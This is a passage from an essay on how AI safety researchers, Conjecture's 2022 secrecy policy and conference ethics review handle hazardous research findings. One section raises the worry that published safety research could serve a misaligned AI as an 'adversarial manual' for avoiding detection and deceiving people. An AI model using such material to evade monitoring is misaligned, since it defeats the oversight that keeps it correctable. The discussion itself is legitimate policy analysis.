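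Wentworth therefore thought theorists could usually publish without much worry, as long as they produced no such demonstration, had no large following outside alignment and were not working on something that would improve capabilities immediately. If a result would immediately improve capabilities, he would keep it unpublished and perhaps tell no one. He would take precautions against spies only if an adversary was probably watching and the result seemed likely to bring a very large and immediate gain. He expected most secrecy to last only until the researcher had tested whether the idea mattered.

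These principles take little effort to follow, but they require an author to stay obscure. Someone who becomes famous five years later will attract readers to everything they have already posted. Wentworth recognised this problem and advised researchers to plan for it.

He gave the unilateralist's curse little weight, arguing that it matters only for ideas that many people have, and that such ideas can't stay secret for long anyway. That is fair if hundreds of people have the idea. But in the model, there is an even chance that somebody publishes a mildly harmful finding when only four people have it, and four people could keep a secret if they agreed to.

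Byrnes objected that the danger comes from a few pioneers rather than the crowd. He compared them to someone trying to build the first rocket while everybody else is excited about faster trains. The rocket builder needs heat-resistant tiles and will search the literature on them, however few citations it has. Wentworth wrote that he was "basically convinced" he had to take this case seriously. He worked on a subject that a pioneer might look into, and so little technical work existed on it that the pioneer could easily find his.

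Another commenter thought the approach was self-defeating, because research can help only if the people who build powerful AI eventually use it, and the field can attract talented people only if they can win some recognition there. A third described a slower failure, in which a theorist could publish one harmless result after another until a final insight turned them all into a major advance. Even if she kept that insight secret, 95% of what anyone needed would already be public.

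Wentworth guessed that, without a demonstration, publishing 95% of the insights behind an advance would shorten the time until a stranger achieved it by only about 10%, and publishing all of them by 20%. He had no data for these figures. He also accepted part of the objection to publishing, because he thought the alignment research most likely to succeed was also the most likely to be useful for capabilities. If he came to regret publishing something, his work would probably have turned out to matter.

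### Keeping other people's secrets

Wentworth's principles cover a researcher's own ideas. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, proposed a rule for ideas that somebody else has shared. If a colleague tells you something they believe would be dangerous if it spread, Ruthenis's rule is to keep it to yourself, even if you think the worry is absurd.

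The argument starts from the fact that alignment researchers have very different ideas about how AI could go wrong. Some of these ideas are closer to the truth than others, but nobody knows which. If everyone feels free to repeat whatever seems harmless to them, dangerous information will get out too, because most people won't recognise that it's dangerous. Or people will foresee this and share ideas only with those who already agree with them.

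Taken literally, the rule would let a stranger forbid you to mention something as ordinary as birds. Ruthenis therefore added an exception that lets you discuss anything you already knew or later reach through your own research. With this exception, being told a secret doesn't make you more likely to spread it than if you hadn't been told.

A researcher who consults colleagues increases the number of people who could publish her finding. If they all follow Ruthenis's rule, she can get their advice without making publication more likely. The rule doesn't stop a stranger who discovers the same thing from publishing it.

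One reader imagined Alice describing her research and Bob, an unrelated person, thinking it dangerous, and asked why Bob's opinion should count. Some people think nearly everything is dangerous, so a rule that deferred to all their worries would give the most worried person a veto over the whole field. Tamsin Leake, another alignment researcher, answered that only the person who told you a secret can require you to keep it, so Bob has no say if Alice is happy for you to discuss her work. Ruthenis confirmed this.

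The reader then restated the rule with a time limit. Someone who would have learned something by a certain date without being told must keep it private only until that date. This version is more precise, but people must guess when they would have made a discovery they have already heard about, and they will be tempted to pick an early date. Ruthenis had noticed the related problem that a secret can steer someone's research without their realising it, so that they later believe they discovered it independently.

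*My Mental Model of Infohazards* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that a secret known to several people but not to everyone makes nobody safer and only gives those who know it an advantage over the rest, so anyone who strongly suspects that somebody else has the same dangerous information should eventually broadcast it. This may be right when everyone will soon learn the secret and can then protect themselves, but it is a poor rule for a finding that nobody can defend against, where every year of delay is useful.

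### A call to stop publishing

In 2024 Leake went much further than Ruthenis and asked people to stop publishing ideas and research about AI altogether. Leake argued that alignment researchers should share their work privately with colleagues they trust and use LessWrong to teach clear thinking, which might lead people to see the danger for themselves. Leake knew of no system for sharing research privately, four years after the discussion of Kosoy's post and two years after porby's search. Until there was one, Leake advised researchers to tell nobody their ideas, and suggested that anyone who found this too difficult could stop thinking about AI and play a video game instead.

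Leake argued that alignment is a race. Many more people are trying to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, than are trying to make it safe, and they have much more money. An idea that helps both groups equally therefore does harm. Drawing attention to such an idea does harm even if it is already public, because more people will then use it. Leake also argued that each unpublished idea slightly improves the odds of success, whatever anyone else does.

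That last claim is reasonable if the damage comes from thousands of small contributions, since leaving one out makes the total a little smaller. It fails for a single dangerous insight that several people have, because one publication releases all of it.

Much of the discussion was about whether alignment researchers produce dangerous ideas at all. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, pointed out that more than ten times as many people worked on capabilities as on safety, so if every safety researcher switched to capabilities and was just as good at it, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10%. If they all stopped publishing and this halved their progress, the world would lose half its safety research.

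A commenter replied with the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly for safety, and the commenter said it had allowed OpenAI to turn a strange text predictor into a product that almost anyone could use. Greenblatt doubted that the method had made that much difference. If it did, it is an example of a rare, very large side effect that people would miss by looking only at averages.

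Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended part of Leake's view by arguing that making AI more helpful lets companies earn more from it, which attracts investment and speeds up the development of systems that nobody knows how to control. A safety paper can have this effect without any capabilities insight, by making a product more reliable. None of the tests for comparing safety with capabilities measures this harm directly.

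Lawrence Chan, another safety researcher, thought very few capabilities insights had come from alignment work, perhaps none, and asked for examples. Because Leake might not want to draw attention to them, he suggested that a trusted third party check them in private. This would be a sensible way to settle the matter, since critics of secrecy can't tell whether good evidence for it exists if its supporters can't present that evidence in public.

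### The case for openness

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in an essay that alignment researchers expect too much from lone geniuses. Most sciences advance because many people build on one another's results, and Millidge expected the same of alignment. Some researchers had suggested sharing dangerous work only within a trusted group, but Millidge thought such a group would soon receive more requests than it could handle and would exclude most of the people who were going to have the important ideas. If only the machine-learning experts of 2012 had been allowed to learn about later advances, almost everyone who has since contributed would never have entered the field. Albert Einstein did his early work while employed at a Swiss patent office, and he could not have done it if physics professors had shared their theories only with one another.

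Millidge added that capabilities researchers were already sharing their results freely and could quickly find out whether an idea worked. Alignment researchers had fewer colleagues and weaker tests of their ideas, so secrecy would put them even further behind.

Critics replied that some fields do depend on a few people. Their main example was Claude Shannon, who worked out most of the basic theory of information at Bell Labs in the 1940s. One of them argued that nobody else was close to his central discovery that a communication channel has a single capacity, whatever kind of message it carries. Others pointed to earlier work by Ralph Hartley and doubted that engineers would have waited long for the theory without Shannon.

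This historical dispute affects both how dangerous leaks are and how much secrecy holds researchers back. If a few compact ideas drive progress, a single leak can do great damage, and a small private group might manage without the rest of the field. If progress comes from thousands of small improvements, most individual secrets aren't worth keeping, and keeping them cuts researchers off from the help they need. Kosoy had said that researchers would need to understand how progress happens before deciding what to publish, but forum members never agreed on how it happens.

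Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to Leake with a more practical argument. He said that good ideas for improving AI are rare, and that it is very hard to persuade anyone to try one, because capabilities researchers already have too many ideas of their own and don't know which ones work. Gao thought fear did more damage than leaks, particularly when people became afraid even to think about capabilities. Another commenter added that researchers far from the leading companies tend to overestimate how new their insights are, and that those too scared to test them never find out.

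The same commenter made an exception for researchers who find a cheaper way to train models and confirm with experiments that it works. They should think again before publishing. This applies to the doctoral student, who has measured a one-third saving in computing. Leake would tell her to keep the whole project private, but Wentworth's principles and the commenter's exception would let her publish the monitor if she could do so without revealing the saving.

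### When the readers are AI systems

Forum members had still not agreed on guidelines by 2026. In November 2022 Roman Leventov asked on LessWrong what the best current policy was for research on the safety of human-level AI, and received two comments. In August 2026 LessWrong's reference page on information hazards listed no attempt at guidelines from 2025 or 2026. The list is incomplete, since it omits Leake's post, but it would probably include a policy that most researchers followed.

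Some of the newer discussion was about language models, which companies train on internet text that includes these forums. Wentworth's defence of obscurity fails here, as a commenter told him in 2022, because a model in training can take in every post, however few people have read it. That commenter thought the effect was mostly good, since the posts might make AI systems better at alignment research, but they might also help a system learn to deceive.

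By 2025 writers on the forums were discussing two related dangers. One was that stories and predictions about AI systems turning against people might make models more likely to behave that way. *Is Open Alignment Research Creating an Infohazard?* raises the other: published safety research could serve a misaligned system as an "adversarial manual" for avoiding detection. The proposed remedies were for AI developers to leave some of this text out of training data and for website owners to block the programs that collect it. Supporters of blocking admitted that no method was completely reliable.

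These proposals did not necessarily ask anyone to write less. One essayist on the subject added a notice saying that people who fear AI should keep sharing their opinions, because the problem should be addressed in training and a few people's silence would make no difference among trillions of fragments of text. A reader pointed out that warnings would have been a mistake only if ordinary human writing was otherwise safe to train on, and that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* had already put the idea of a murderous computer into the data.

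Filtering would move this decision from thousands of authors to the companies that train models. Far fewer people would have to cooperate than under Kosoy's or Leake's guidelines, but forum writers would have no way to check that the companies had cooperated.

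## Conjecture's written secrecy policy of 2022

The forum discussions produced no binding rules, but an employer can write secrecy rules and dismiss people who break them. In 2022 Connor Leahy, who had once decided to keep his copy of GPT-2 private, was running Conjecture, a new alignment company in London. It had about $10 million, mostly from venture capitalists. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which the company posted on 29 July, is probably the most detailed set of secrecy rules that an AI safety organisation has made public. Vanessa Kosoy, John Wentworth, Steven Byrnes and Eliezer Yudkowsky were among those who gave feedback on it.

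Leahy had helped run EleutherAI, whose discussions anyone could follow, and had found it hard to contain a risky idea there. When Conjecture launched in the spring of 2022, he said it would keep research private by default, so that people would share things deliberately instead of automatically. MIRI had reasoned in much the same way four years earlier but had announced only a default. Conjecture also wrote down who could know about a project, who could change that, and what would happen to someone who leaked.

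### What the rules covered

The policy applied only to information that could bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. It explicitly excluded information that was merely embarrassing or bad for the company's reputation. This makes Conjecture's secrecy easier to interpret than MIRI's, which was partly meant to save time and let researchers think freely.

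Conjecture gave five examples of leaks. Three were obvious: code that trains neural networks faster, a technique for doing so, and a theory that leads to such a technique. The other two were revealing that Conjecture had used a published method for faster training, and revealing that it was even interested in one. Employees were to keep both secret because disclosure would draw attention to the method. Bostrom had described the same hazard, but few researchers would think to keep quiet about a paper they had read.

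Every project had one of three disclosure levels. Only specific, named people could know about a secret project. A private project could be shared with a looser group, such as everyone at Conjecture or the staff of another safety organisation, but Conjecture advised employees to avoid this level where they could because its boundaries were vague. Anyone could know about a public project, though Conjecture still asked employees to use discretion, since it might be willing to discuss something at a conference without wanting to email everyone about it.

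The policy's secrecy levels generally applied to whole projects or code repositories, because one secret is easier to keep track of than a hundred. Conjecture accepted that this would hide some harmless work along with the dangerous parts.

Each secret or private project had an access document, which listed the people or groups who knew about it and any details they could discuss more widely. The list would be useful to a spy, and Conjecture called it a minor security hazard, but without it nobody could be sure who they were allowed to discuss the project with.

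One person, the "infohazard coordinator", had access to every secret and private project. Leahy, the chief executive, held this role, and his co-founders Gabriel Alfour and Sid Black were next in line for it. Staff could take their doubts to him, and he would know everything the company was working on or deliberately avoiding.

### The arithmetic of small circles

Conjecture kept secrets from most of its own staff because, in its words, "trust does not scale". If each person keeps a secret with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ people keep it with probability $p^n$. Conjecture calculated this for 30 people, and the same formula gives the figures for smaller groups.

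| Chance that each person keeps the secret | 5 people | 10 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

Dividing the company into small circles limits how many people can leak each secret, but it doesn't make anyone more discreet. Suppose 30 people who are each 95% reliable work on six secrets, five people to each. Any particular secret has a 77% chance of staying safe, compared with 21% if everyone knew it, but there is still a 79% chance that at least one gets out. The coordinator could expose all six because he is in every circle.

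The formula also leaves out time. Conjecture pointed out that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If each person has a 95% chance of staying silent for a year, five people have a 46% chance of keeping a secret for three years. The company added, with some irony, that this mattered less if AGI was coming soon.

These figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows how often alignment researchers leak, but they show why a rule that sounds excessive, such as not telling a romantic partner, might be reasonable. Conjecture argued that one employee may have good reason to trust their partner, but the rest of the team would then have to trust that partner too, and the partners of everyone else who made the same exception.

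### One project at three levels

Suppose the doctoral student finishes her degree and joins Conjecture, bringing her monitor for hidden instructions and her cheaper way of training models. Two colleagues want to work on the project with her. She asks Leahy to make it secret, and by default he accepts. To refuse, he has to show that the case is too complicated to accept immediately. Conjecture expected any new project that could conceivably improve capabilities to start as secret.

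She and Leahy go over what the project covers, what she has already written down, who knows about it and who should. She lists the four of them in the access document and moves her notes and code into a folder that only they can open. From then on they discuss the work aloud when they can, because written messages leave copies.

The team then wants help from an engineer. The student raises it with the project leader, or decides on a proposal herself if she is the leader, and tells all the members so that they can object. If anyone objects, Leahy has the final word. He can also veto the engineer when nobody objects, but he is supposed to do this only if he knows something about the engineer that the others don't.

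If colleagues elsewhere in the company ask what she does all day, she can tell them only that she has a secret project. Jessica Taylor had wanted this arrangement at MIRI in place of its rule against asking. Conjecture's advice was a little awkward, though. Employees were not supposed to volunteer that they had secrets, and ideally nobody would know how many secret projects existed. But if someone asked them directly, they had to admit that they were following a policy of hiding certain things and explain why. Before she could say anything about the monitor itself, everyone who knew the secret would have to agree and record the permitted details in the access document.

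A year later, she wants to show the work to researchers at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. This would change the project from secret to private, so all four researchers and Leahy must agree. Before she talks to someone at Redwood, she checks whether anyone there has already heard about it. She explains the risks and which groups have access, and afterwards tells her colleagues at Conjecture whom she informed. Nobody may put the work in a paper or post it on a forum.

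To publish it, she again needs every member's agreement. The team must also consult trusted people outside the company and get "a strong majority" of them to agree. Conjecture didn't say how large that majority had to be.

The training shortcut in the student's project may keep her from sharing the monitor, which is useful and fairly safe to publish. Conjecture's guidance for employees suggests splitting off the worrying part as a separate secret project and leaving the rest public. This works only if readers can't guess the shortcut from the monitor.

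Conjecture told staff to assume that anything public would stay public, and warned that trying to hide it again could attract more attention. Someone who wanted to make an existing project secret had to persuade Leahy and usually the project leader. If the project had been private, the team would, where feasible, tell everyone who knew about it that it was now secret and have them read the policy.

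### The outsiders who were never named

Requiring outside approval was the most unusual part of the policy, because it gave people with no stake in the company a say in what it published. But the panel didn't exist when the policy came out. Conjecture wrote that it was still contacting people and would add their names once they confirmed. It named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples of people it was considering. The company's own copy of the policy still has this placeholder text instead of a list of members, and it is unclear whether a panel ever met.

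The formal model of the unilateralist's curse gives a rough idea of what such a panel could have added. If the five insiders judge a mildly harmful finding independently, requiring unanimity already makes a mistaken release extremely unlikely, so the panel would add little. If they all share the same error, they will approve the release 15.9% of the time. Also requiring approval from at least three of four independent outsiders would then reduce the chance of release to about 0.2%.

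So the panel was most valuable for catching mistakes that everyone at Conjecture would make. The four candidates might have been only moderately good at this. All were alignment researchers who already worried a lot about AI, so they probably shared some of the company's errors. They would have been better at noticing a capabilities risk the team had missed than at telling the team that its fears were exaggerated.

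### Contracts, dismissal and reputation

Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy. Anyone who leaked deliberately, including senior managers, would lose their job at once. The company expected some accidental leaks and promised to be lenient about them in the first few months. It wanted people to report their own mistakes quickly so that it could improve the rules.

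This distinction is sensible, because employees who expect to lose their jobs over an accident will hide it. But Leahy decided whether a leak was deliberate. He could rule alone, though he had to explain the decision to everyone who knew the secret, and Conjecture argued that his reputation would be at stake. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would judge the case, perhaps with help from the outside panel. A person accused of leaking had to rely on the fairness of a boss who had also approved the project's secrecy and might have vetoed its publication.

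Conjecture couldn't dismiss people who worked elsewhere, such as the Redwood researchers in the example, so for them it relied mostly on reputation. Alignment was a small field, and anyone who leaked an agreed secret would struggle to regain trust. The company thought this was enough "at current scale", which implies that reputation would become a weaker deterrent as the field grew. Leakers are also hard to punish when nobody can identify them, especially if a stranger could have discovered the same thing independently.

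Former employees pose a similar problem. By June 2023 the two people who wrote under the name janus had left Conjecture, as had many of its interpretability researchers. Beren Millidge, who argued for open alignment research, had reportedly left too. A nondisclosure agreement can still apply after someone leaves, but enforcing it in court might require a company to draw attention to what it wants to hide.

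Conjecture paid more attention to how secrecy feels than MIRI had in its announcement. Most of Conjecture's staff were young immigrants who socialised mainly with their colleagues, and colleagues talk about work. The company recognised that lonely or stressed people are more likely to leak, so it considered, but did not guarantee, giving people at least one project they could discuss or letting a trusted friend know roughly what a secret project was about. It also said, more harshly, that it should by default avoid employing people who struggle to keep secrets, though it admitted that few people can predict whether they will.

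### Why one company's rules needed a second company

Conjecture hoped other organisations would adopt similar policies. Researchers from different organisations often say very little to each other because neither knows what the other will repeat, or to whom. If both work under the same three levels, one can say that an idea is private to their two organisations, and the other will know what that means. Both organisations' coordinators would have access to a joint project, and the organisations would choose at least one person they both trusted to settle disagreements about disclosure.

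This could have partly addressed Kosoy's worry about groups withholding their best safety ideas from each other. It might also have reduced the effort of agreeing on new terms for every conversation.

Conjecture's policy could make conversation less equal when the other person isn't bound by the same rules. In one of its practice scenarios, an employee at a social event hears a stranger describe a very good idea related to the employee's secret project. Conjecture told the employee not to discuss the project or anything related to it, even if the two might never meet again, but said the employee could find out how far the stranger had got. The stranger gives away information and gets none back, and may spend another year on something Conjecture has already finished. If strangers realise this, they will probably become more guarded too.

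### Slow decisions

Ben Pace of Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, found the policy thoughtful but was worried by his first impression of it. He opposed decisions by consensus in any organisation that needed to move fast. He preferred to give each decision to one person, with or without letting a set number of colleagues vote to block it. Another reader noticed that the more people knew a secret, the harder it would be to reclassify it as private, since each of them had to agree.

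When everyone has a veto, a project usually becomes harder to publish as it recruits more helpers. In the formal model, two people both approve a mildly useful finding 71% of the time, but ten people all approve it only 18% of the time. Under Conjecture's policy, making a project secret was much easier than lifting the secrecy, because one person could ask for it and the coordinator would normally agree.

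Pace expected outside reviewers to be slower still. Lightcone generally assumed that an outside party would take months to do a task expected to take days. Pace suggested asking the reviewers to promise to vote within about a month of each request.

Pace also worried that a busy coordinator would hold up everybody's research. He imagined a project finishing two months later than it could have because the team put off sharing it with three helpful colleagues while the coordinator never had time to discuss it. He proposed deadlines for the coordinator: the same day for a question about sharing a private project, two days for adding someone to a secret one, and five working days for an opinion on changing a project's level.

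Conjecture had partly anticipated this complaint. In the scenario about the stranger with a good idea, it called the slowness of the process "a feature and not a bug", since a person who feels rushed is more likely to say something they can't take back. That is a good reason for an employee to pause before speaking to a stranger, but a poor reason to make a colleague wait three weeks for an answer. Pace's deadlines would have removed the delay for colleagues without rushing employees who were talking to strangers.

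### One person who knows everything

Pace also objected that if Leahy, the chief executive, were the only person who knew all the secrets, he couldn't discuss the company's whole strategy with anyone. Pace had found it very difficult to make strategic decisions that way. He recommended that at least two people know everything, which would have slightly increased the risk of a leak but also given the company someone able to tell Leahy that he was wrong.

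In June 2023 two anonymous writers, one of them a technical safety researcher, developed this into a criticism of how the company was run. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, they described the policy as a fairly standard way of separating projects, similar to those used in hedge funds and classified research, and thought it may have been good for Conjecture to adopt it. But they argued that it gave Leahy even more power than the head of a technology company usually has. They said employees might not know that large parts of the company's work existed, so they could hardly judge its strategy or tell whether the company was adding to the risk from AI.

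The writers pointed out that employees who object are one of the main checks on technology companies. For example, Google withdrew from Project Maven, an American military project, after its staff protested. Employees can't protest or resign over a project they have never heard of. The writers were unsure how serious this problem was at Conjecture, because they didn't know how much of its work was secret.

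Outside critics had a similar difficulty. By then Conjecture had moved to a new research plan called cognitive emulation, which aimed to build AI systems that reason in steps resembling human thought, and was withholding details under the secrecy policy. The critics thought the plan sounded extremely ambitious and couldn't tell whether it was realistic. They suggested that if it really contained hazards, Conjecture should show it to a few trusted researchers.

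The critics also doubted that the policy would last. As far as they knew, Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it at any time. The founders held most of the voting shares, and venture capitalists owned about a third of the company. Leahy had also changed his mind before. He held back his large GPT-2 copy until November 2019, helped EleutherAI release much bigger models from 2021, and then introduced a policy that the critics considered among the most restrictive at any AI company. They wanted Conjecture to arrange for an outside board to take control if, for instance, AGI seemed imminent.

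The policy's published rules restricted who could learn about a capabilities insight, but not what Conjecture could do with it. A company that secretly knows how to train models more cheaply has an obvious commercial use for that knowledge. Conjecture had separately committed not to build models beyond the state of the art for its products, but staff outside a secret project would have had trouble checking that it was keeping this commitment.

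Conjecture's leaders called the criticism a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They did not address the secrecy policy or Leahy's role as coordinator, but they disputed the charge that the company was closed to outsiders. They wrote that in August 2022 they had discussed their plans at length with about 15 people who advised on grants, and with the staff of a large fund. They considered this a more thorough audit than almost any other safety organisation had been through. They also offered to debate anyone in public.

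The confidential discussion is a fair answer to the claim that nobody outside the company had examined its plans, at least as they stood in 2022. But the reviewers were potential funders deciding whether to give money, not whether a finding was safe to release, and the cognitive emulation plan came later.

Other readers defended the policy itself. One said that just having such a document put Conjecture "leagues above" OpenAI and Anthropic. Another argued that a single coordinator would be dangerous only if he stood to gain by betraying everyone else, and that Leahy had every reason to want humanity to survive. This reader was more afraid of employees who didn't take the risks seriously and might leave to start their own projects. That is a reasonable answer to fears about Leahy's motives, but the argument for shared review is mostly about honest mistakes, which he could make even with good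 motives.

A reader who had known some of the founders at EleutherAI was disappointed by Conjecture's public research. He or she couldn't tell whether the secrecy policy was hiding better work, the company was too new, or the research was difficult. MIRI's donors had faced the same uncertainty in 2019.

### What became of the policy

Four months after publishing the policy, Conjecture reported on it in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). The policy bound all employees. Many people and organisations had praised it, but none had publicly committed to a similar one, and Conjecture knew of only one that had adopted one privately. One of Conjecture's main reasons for publishing the policy was to make conversations between organisations easier, but with so little adoption, this benefit had little chance to develop.

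The report didn't cover how the rules were working inside the company. One reader had asked for that in July, while noting that an update might itself leak something. Conjecture could perhaps have published how many requests for secrecy it had refused, or how long decisions took, but publishing the number of secret projects would have broken its own rule, since even employees weren't supposed to know it. All staff were meant to discuss the policy every quarter, but outsiders never learned whether those discussions changed anything.

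The retrospective shows that an organisation can keep one type of finding strictly secret while being more open about the rest. Conjecture decided that it had spent too long polishing its papers and promised to publish faster, including work that was imperfect or "sometimes even stupid", while still withholding anything hazardous. Because the written policy separated hazardous work from imperfect work, researchers didn't need to treat every rough result as potentially dangerous.

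Conjecture was still using the policy to withhold research in June 2023. It is unclear how strictly the company applied it after that. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing. He stopped being chief executive and became the US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that briefs American lawmakers on the danger of superintelligence and wants a worldwide ban on developing it.

The published rules named successors for the coordinator but had no procedure for the company's closure. Without an employer, nobody can dismiss a leaker, update the access documents or call a vote on releasing old work. Former staff may still have obligations under their nondisclosure agreements, but if Conjecture had any dangerous findings left, keeping them secret now depends largely on the judgement of the people who know them.

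## Ethics review at machine-learning conferences

Conjecture's rules bound only its own staff, and Kosoy intended her guidelines for people who shared her fears about AI. Most AI researchers belong to neither group, but they want to publish at the big conferences to get jobs and funding. A conference can therefore make demands on people who have never heard of an information hazard. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has reviewed papers for ethical problems since 2020. Its reviewers flag a few percent of submissions, most often for problems such as bias, privacy and poor data, and the conference very rarely rejects a paper on ethical grounds.

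Researchers had already shown some support for reviewing work before publication. In a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, a majority agreed that machine-learning institutions should review work for potential harms before it is published. "Institutions" includes universities and companies, so someone could agree with this and still not want a conference to block papers. A smaller survey in 2023 asked experts on advanced AI from companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices, including an internal review for harm before publishing research. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied, and on average they agreed with each of the 50 practices. This suggests goodwill, but it is weak evidence of what they would accept if a practice held up their own papers.

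### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, which Salesforce had consulted about its language model in 2019, spent two years discussing publication with researchers. It then made six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), two for individual researchers, two for research leaders, and two for conferences and journals.

It asked researchers to report three things in every paper: what the work contributes and why they did it, what its consequences might be, and how much computing it took. The computing figure, which outsiders had to guess for GPT-2, helps others estimate how easily someone could build the same system. It advised researchers to concentrate on the difference their own result makes and to cite other people's work for the general dangers of the field. The second recommendation was to make discussing consequences normal, for example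 by holding a seminar on what a project might lead to.

Research leaders should ask about consequences while a project is still an idea and easy to change. They should also praise people who point out risks. Otherwise researchers may keep quiet because they fear losing funding, or fear that a competitor will publish first while their own paper waits for review.

Partnership on AI wanted conferences to separate two tasks. Ordinary peer reviewers would judge whether authors had thought seriously about consequences, much as they judge whether authors know the earlier literature. A separate panel of experts from several fields would decide whether a paper was too dangerous to publish in full. The panel would first look for a way to publish part of the work, perhaps by removing passages, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. It should not rely on the authors' account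 of the risks, because authors would soon learn to play them down.

This division is sensible, but the recommendations suit some hazards better than others. The Partnership thought authors could say less about work that is far from any application, such as a new gradient descent technique, which has too many possible consequences to list. The doctoral student's cheaper way of training models is similar. The Partnership also suggested sorting AI research into risk levels, with more scrutiny for techniques that make some activity vastly easier to scale up. Her shortcut might qualify for that scrutiny, but the proposed levels were only a first sketch.

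Partnership on AI described on its project page how careful decisions can clash when people make them separately. For example, a team might withhold its training data for safety reasons, and a conference that requires all data to be public might reject its paper. A company might delay a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor might use the time to launch a similar system without any. A researcher might keep a discovery private and lose the credit, because there is no way to register it without publishing. Among other ideas, the Partnership suggested a pool of experts, bound by nondisclosure agreements, whom researchers could consult about difficult cases. Forum members had proposed a list of trusted advisers in 2020, but the Partnership's version would have been open to people who didn't share the forum members' beliefs about AI.

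### What happens to a submitted paper

If the student submits her paper on the monitor to NeurIPS, she first completes a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and the effects of her work on society. In 2021 the checklist replaced the statement on broader impact that authors had to write the year before. Under its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) expects her to consider possible harms but doesn't require a separate section about them. It also tells reviewers to reward authors who are frank about such harms, as the Partnership had wanted.

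Several reviewers then judge the science, and an area chair oversees them. Any of them can flag the paper for ethics review under one of eight headings, including "Safety and security". They are supposed to flag only concerns that would justify rejection if correct.

If someone flags an ethical concern about a paper, specialist ethics reviewers read it. They check whether the concern is valid, whether there are others, and whether the author's precautions are adequate, and they can suggest more. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, mostly between 6 and 20 July. The author sees the reviewers' comments and can reply.

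Ethics reviewers can advise on a paper but can't reject it. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair consider their advice along with everything else. In extreme cases, the program chairs, who run the selection of papers, can reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science is. This gives people outside the project a say without letting one worried specialist block a useful paper. The drawback is that the people who decide are chosen mainly for their ability to judge machine learning.

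The student may also find that the conference's rules conflict. NeurIPS asks authors to release high-risk models with safeguards, and to follow a system owner's disclosure procedures before publishing a security flaw. It also asks that every submission include enough information for others to reproduce the results. If she leaves out details of the monitor because they would reveal her training shortcut, a reviewer may well mark her down.

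NeurIPS publishes the ordinary reviews of accepted papers but lets authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews. An ordinary reviewer who explains how somebody could misuse the monitor may therefore make that explanation public.

### What reviewers flag

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) lists why papers were flagged that year, and NeurIPS (2023) lists the reasons for the next two years. The 2023 figures are the latest available. All the figures cover the conference's main track, and one paper can have several flags.

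| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | 9,122 | 10,411 | 12,345 |
| Papers flagged | 265 | 362 | 395 |
| Bias and discrimination | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Privacy and security, such as consent | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Inadequate data or evaluation | 22 | 35 | 83 |
| Inappropriate applications or impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Irresponsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 |
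| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |

None of these headings means that publishing the paper would be dangerous. "Inappropriate applications or impact" comes closest, and reviewers chose it for 13% to 20% of flagged papers. That probably overstates concern about hazard, since the form's example was human rights. Some flags under "privacy and security" involved hazard. In 2021, for instance, ethics reviewers found that some authors had described attacks on systems in public use without properly warning the operators. They also worried about programs that generate realistic fake text, faces and voices.

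The ethics reviewers' expertise had a similar slant. Of the 105 reviewers in 2021, 92 had expertise in bias and fairness and 47 in harmful applications. No expertise category covered findings that help other people build more powerful AI.

Rejections on ethical grounds are very rare. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that their authors address an ethical problem, and all of them did. It rejected one main-conference paper on ethical grounds because the authors couldn't realistically make the necessary changes in time. It also rejected one paper from its separate datasets track, partly for ethical reasons. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four dataset papers and left the final decision to that track's chairs. NeurIPS didn't report the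 number of rejections for 2023.

Many flags turn out to be mistakes. Luccioni and colleagues counted 419 flagged papers in the main NeurIPS conference in 2022, and 103 of them had no apparent ethical issue. Their total is somewhat higher than the one NeurIPS later reported. In 2021 some reviewers had flagged papers simply because the results were badly presented. Organisers also searched submissions for words such as "surveillance" and for the names of withdrawn datasets, and found problems that every reviewer had missed. Such a search is unlikely to catch a hazardous idea, because an author who hasn't noticed the hazard won't have used the words being searched for.

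The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) have a comparable system. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), reviewers flagged 391 papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review, and the ethics committee recommended rejecting four. Many reviewers flag a paper only because it lacks the optional ethics section, according to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*.

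The ACL committee does consider hazards from publication, since attacks on language models were one of its three main themes in 2024. It advised authors to warn the company concerned before publishing, as people who find software flaws generally do. That works when the flaw is in one company's product, but Partnership on AI had pointed out that it is unclear whom to warn about a method for making realistic fake video, because the weakness is in human eyesight.

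### Papers that are already public

NeurIPS lets authors post a paper online under their own names before or during the review, and many use arXiv, a website where researchers share manuscripts. In 2021, submissions were due on 28 May, and ethics reviewers could start only after the first reviews were in, at the beginning of August. A paper posted on the day of the deadline would have been public for more than nine weeks before any specialist considered whether publishing it was wise.

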